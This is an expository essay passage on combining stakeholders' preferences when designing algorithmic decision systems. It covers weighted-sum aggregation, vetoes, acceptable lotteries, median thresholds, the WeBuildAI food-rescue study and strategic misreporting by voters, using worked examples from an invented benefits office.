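### Comparing one person's gain with another's

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved what a group should do if it is as consistent about gambles as its members. He assumed that each person's preferences follow expected utility, that the group's do too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

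W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

The assumption about indifference means W can depend only on the members' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two options, each member's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two options, and the group's must be too. Only a weighted sum satisfies this for every gamble. If the group must also favour any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the multipliers a₁ to aₙ are positive.

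The theorem doesn't determine the size of the multipliers. Utility has no natural unit, so someone could multiply U₁ by ten, divide a₁ by ten and get the same W. To fix the multipliers, somebody has to judge how much a gain for one person matters compared with a gain for another, and nobody can infer that from the choices either person makes alone.

Averaging the weights makes this judgment implicitly, by treating a move from the worst level to the best on every attribute as equally important to each group. For a claimant, that move may decide whether she keeps her home. Averaging also assumes that the groups' totals can serve as utilities. A would overtake C if claimants' totals counted more than about 3.2 times as much as each other group's, and D would overtake C if the ministry's counted more than about 4.1 times as much.

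Peitler and Schlag propose setting the multipliers so that each person's worst option scores 0 and best option scores 1, then adding up the scores. They prove that this is the only rule that treats everyone alike, respects unanimous preferences, follows expected utility and meets slightly relaxed versions of Arrow's remaining conditions. The rule has two versions, which take the best and worst options either from those actually available or from all that could conceivably arise.

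The version based on available options can give alarming results. With only x and y on offer, it would give x four points and y one, so the fifth child would die. In the invented office, it gives C 2.28, D 1.88, A 1.79 and B 0.91. Removing B makes C the ministry's worst option, which cuts the ministry's score for C from 0.69 to 0, and D then wins by 1.88 to 1.59. An official who wanted the program to decide everything could therefore get her way by deleting B, even though B loses every majority vote.

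The other version handles the kindergarten case well, because the conceivable options include ones in which each of the other children dies, and an extra toy hardly counts next to those. It also keeps the scores steady when B disappears. But somebody has to list the conceivable options, and adding terrible ones for one group makes that group's everyday losses look smaller.

Economists still dispute the ethics of Harsanyi's theorem, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that groups have good reason to violate expected utility. Suppose the invented office can offer an early hearing to only one of two identical claimants. With equal multipliers, a weighted sum rates tossing a coin no higher than picking one of them, though most people would consider the coin fairer. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025)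 proves that a group that violates Harsanyi's unanimity condition only slightly will still act approximately on a weighted sum.

Averaging can also leave a minority with less than its share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal to average people's weights for the choices of self-driving cars. Even when everyone answers honestly, a minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. If a fifth of claimants care only about speed and the rest only about accuracy, the averaged weights are 0.2 and 0.8. When one option is faster and the other more accurate, the minority then wins only if the gain in speed is more than four times the gain in accuracy. If each gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that happens in one dispute in eight.

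### Vetoes, and mixtures that everyone accepts

A veto protects a minority without comparing anyone's gains and losses, but it favours the existing arrangement. In the invented office, any of the four options would stay in place if it were already in use, because every change makes some group worse off. For example, claimants would block a move away from A, and the ministry would block a move away from D.

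For choosing a system's technical design, Bachmann and colleagues mention a different approach, a limited veto called the proportional veto core. Under this rule from social choice theory (the study of collective decisions), a group can block a share of the options roughly proportional to its size. With three equal groups and four options, each group can strike out one. Claimants strike out D, the agency strikes out A and the ministry strikes out B, which leaves C. If either claimants or the ministry struck out C instead, that group would be left with the option it likes least.

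Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, still require everyone to agree but allow mixtures of options, such as sending 90% of requests to a powerful AI model and 10% to a safer one. Each stakeholder accepts a mixture if its average value to them meets their minimum standard. In their example, no single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but they all accept a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% of the three options.

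Suppose the minimum total is 0.50 for claimants and the agency, and 0.475 for the ministry. None of the invented office's four options meets all three minimums. Handling 30% of claims under option A and 70% under option C meets them, with totals of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.477 respectively.

The groups don't have to know these numbers. The method proposes a mixture and asks each stakeholder to accept or reject it. When someone rejects it, the method finds the limit of what they will accept. It mixes an option they accept with one they reject, and adjusts the proportions repeatedly to narrow down where their answer changes. It then proposes a mixture that respects every limit found so far, and continues until everyone agrees or no mixture is left. If none is left, the conflicting demands of a few stakeholders, at most as many as there are options, are enough to prove that no mixture can satisfy everyone.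 If claimants insisted on 0.65, their demand would conflict with the agency's, and the office would know to look for new options.

Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders. But when there are many stakeholders and few options, a version that samples stakeholders at random has to work out the limits of only a small fraction of them. If full agreement is impossible, finding the mixture that the most people accept is computationally hard, even with full knowledge of everyone's preferences.

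The method avoids comparing people's welfare, but it assumes that they judge a mixture by its average. Someone who thinks a program should never refuse a claim won't accept a mixture in which it refuses a few. Identical claimants would also get different procedures, as in any lottery.

Negotiators can reach unanimity by leaving a trade-off unresolved. In March 2026, a working group on Colorado's AI law agreed unanimously after months of tension between consumer advocates and the technology industry, StateScoop reported. According to GovTech, its members represented consumers, hospitals, school districts and companies, and the text appears to offer human review of an adverse decision only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase leaves open how much a company must spend on a review, which a weight would have settled.

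### Thresholds agreed before anyone builds the system

Bachmann and colleagues propose that, before development begins, stakeholders together choose a few measures, such as error and bias, and set a binding threshold on each that the system must meet before anyone may use it. Agreeing early matters because an agency that has already paid for a program has a reason to find its error rate acceptable. Stakeholders may still disagree about whether the tests show that the system has met a threshold, and they would then have to make another collective decision.

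They suggest setting the thresholds with rules based on the median. Suppose claimants would allow a new arrangement at most 50 wrong decisions per 1,000, the agency 70 and the ministry 90. Both the median and the average are 70. If claimants demanded zero wrong decisions to pull the figure down, the average would fall to about 53 but the median would stay at 70.

Setting each threshold at the median vote can produce conditions that no option meets. Suppose the groups also vote on the smallest share of claims that people must decide, and the median is 40%. Among the invented office's options, only C and D make 70 errors or fewer, and only A and B leave at least 40% of claims to people, so no option meets both thresholds, even though each is a sensible compromise. According to Bachmann and colleagues, choosing measures and thresholds jointly, ideally with some guarantee of fairness, is an open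 problem.

### Models that vote for their owners

The best-documented early attempt to build a shared decision rule from people's own weights is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, often based on convenience, and a fifth of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the neediest places might mean longer drives for volunteers.

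The twenty-three participants were staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, and a computer inferred the weight they gave to factors such as travel time, poverty and weeks since the last delivery. Fifteen also wrote their own scoring rules, and ten of them preferred the inferred model when they compared the two. For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Participants thought influence should depend on role, and on average gave staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final decision.

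The researchers ran the combined model on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The model did better on both need and distance, so the feared trade-off didn't appear. But the test can't show how much the voting contributed, because nobody tried a model designed by the staff alone. Dispatchers tended to pick recipients they remembered from recent deliveries, and a program that searches the whole list doesn't have that bias, whatever its weights. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food more evenly than the model did, with an inequality score of 32.

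Participants said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer. Staff found that they disagreed with one another about which recipients should come first, and that volunteers minded driving less than staff had assumed. The people who ate the food did not have models of their own, and staff of the recipient organisations represented them.

Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into use and include those clients next. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argued that collecting and combining individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm. *The Right to AI* (2025), which reviewed nine participatory projects, including WeBuildAI, warned that late consultation often feels like a token gesture.

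### Answers meant to win

All these rules combine what people report, which may not be what they want. Suppose the invented office averages weights and the ministry claims to care only about cost. D then beats C by 0.64 to 0.62, and the ministry gets its favourite. If claimants expect this, their best reply is to claim that they care only about errors, which puts C ahead again by 0.79 to 0.78. Neither group can then do better by changing its answer. The office chooses the same option it would have chosen if everyone had answered honestly, but its records show an average weight of 0.07 on human decisions instead of 0.44. If it used those weights for its next decision, it would nearly ignore something that two of the three groups care about a great deal.

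Feffer and colleagues found that when two groups report strategically, there may be no stable pair of answers, and that whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute. Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from three or more options, without using chance or letting a single voter always decide, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Taking the median avoids this only because it settles one number at a time, and only if each voter wants the result as close as possible to their own figure.

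WeBuildAI's participants could gain more by lying than Lee and colleagues thought. The researchers expected little gain because each model affects many unpredictable decisions, though they wanted to test this in practice. A large food pantry can't foresee which donations will come up, but it will gain on average if its model always favours large organisations.

People also have reason to bluff when they answer yes-or-no questions. In the invented office, if claimants pretended their minimum was 0.56 instead of 0.50, any mixture of A and C that passed would have to put at least 42% of claims under A. If they pretended it was 0.60, no mixture would pass and they would keep A for every claim. Choo and colleagues deliberately do not consider strategic answers.

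*A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, by Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, describes software that tries several rules for combining stakeholders' scores and keeps the one that does best on measures the user picks. An office that uses it doesn't have to defend a particular rule, but whoever picks the measures can influence which rule is chosen.

### What discussion can change

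Rules for combining people's weights take those weights as given, but discussion can change them. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but in discussion were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Companies that make or use such agents, including Meta and Microsoft, helped organise the forum, and outside academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

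The participants could have been open and still cared as much about control as before. Adding a safeguard creates a new option, which can resolve a dispute that no combination of weights would. Suppose claimants in the invented office say they mainly fear being refused by a program. The agency then suggests option E, in which the program grants clear claims and caseworkers decide everything else, including every refusal. The agency estimates that this option would lead to 60 wrong decisions per 1,000, a wait of 22 days and a cost of 120 euros per claim, with a person deciding half of all claims.

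With the groups' original weights, E scores 0.63 for claimants, 0.74 for the agency and 0.50 for the ministry. All three prefer it to C, and it beats A and D by two votes to one, so the order of voting no longer matters. Claimants could still use a veto to keep A, but they score A only 0.02 higher than E, compared with 0.16 higher than C.
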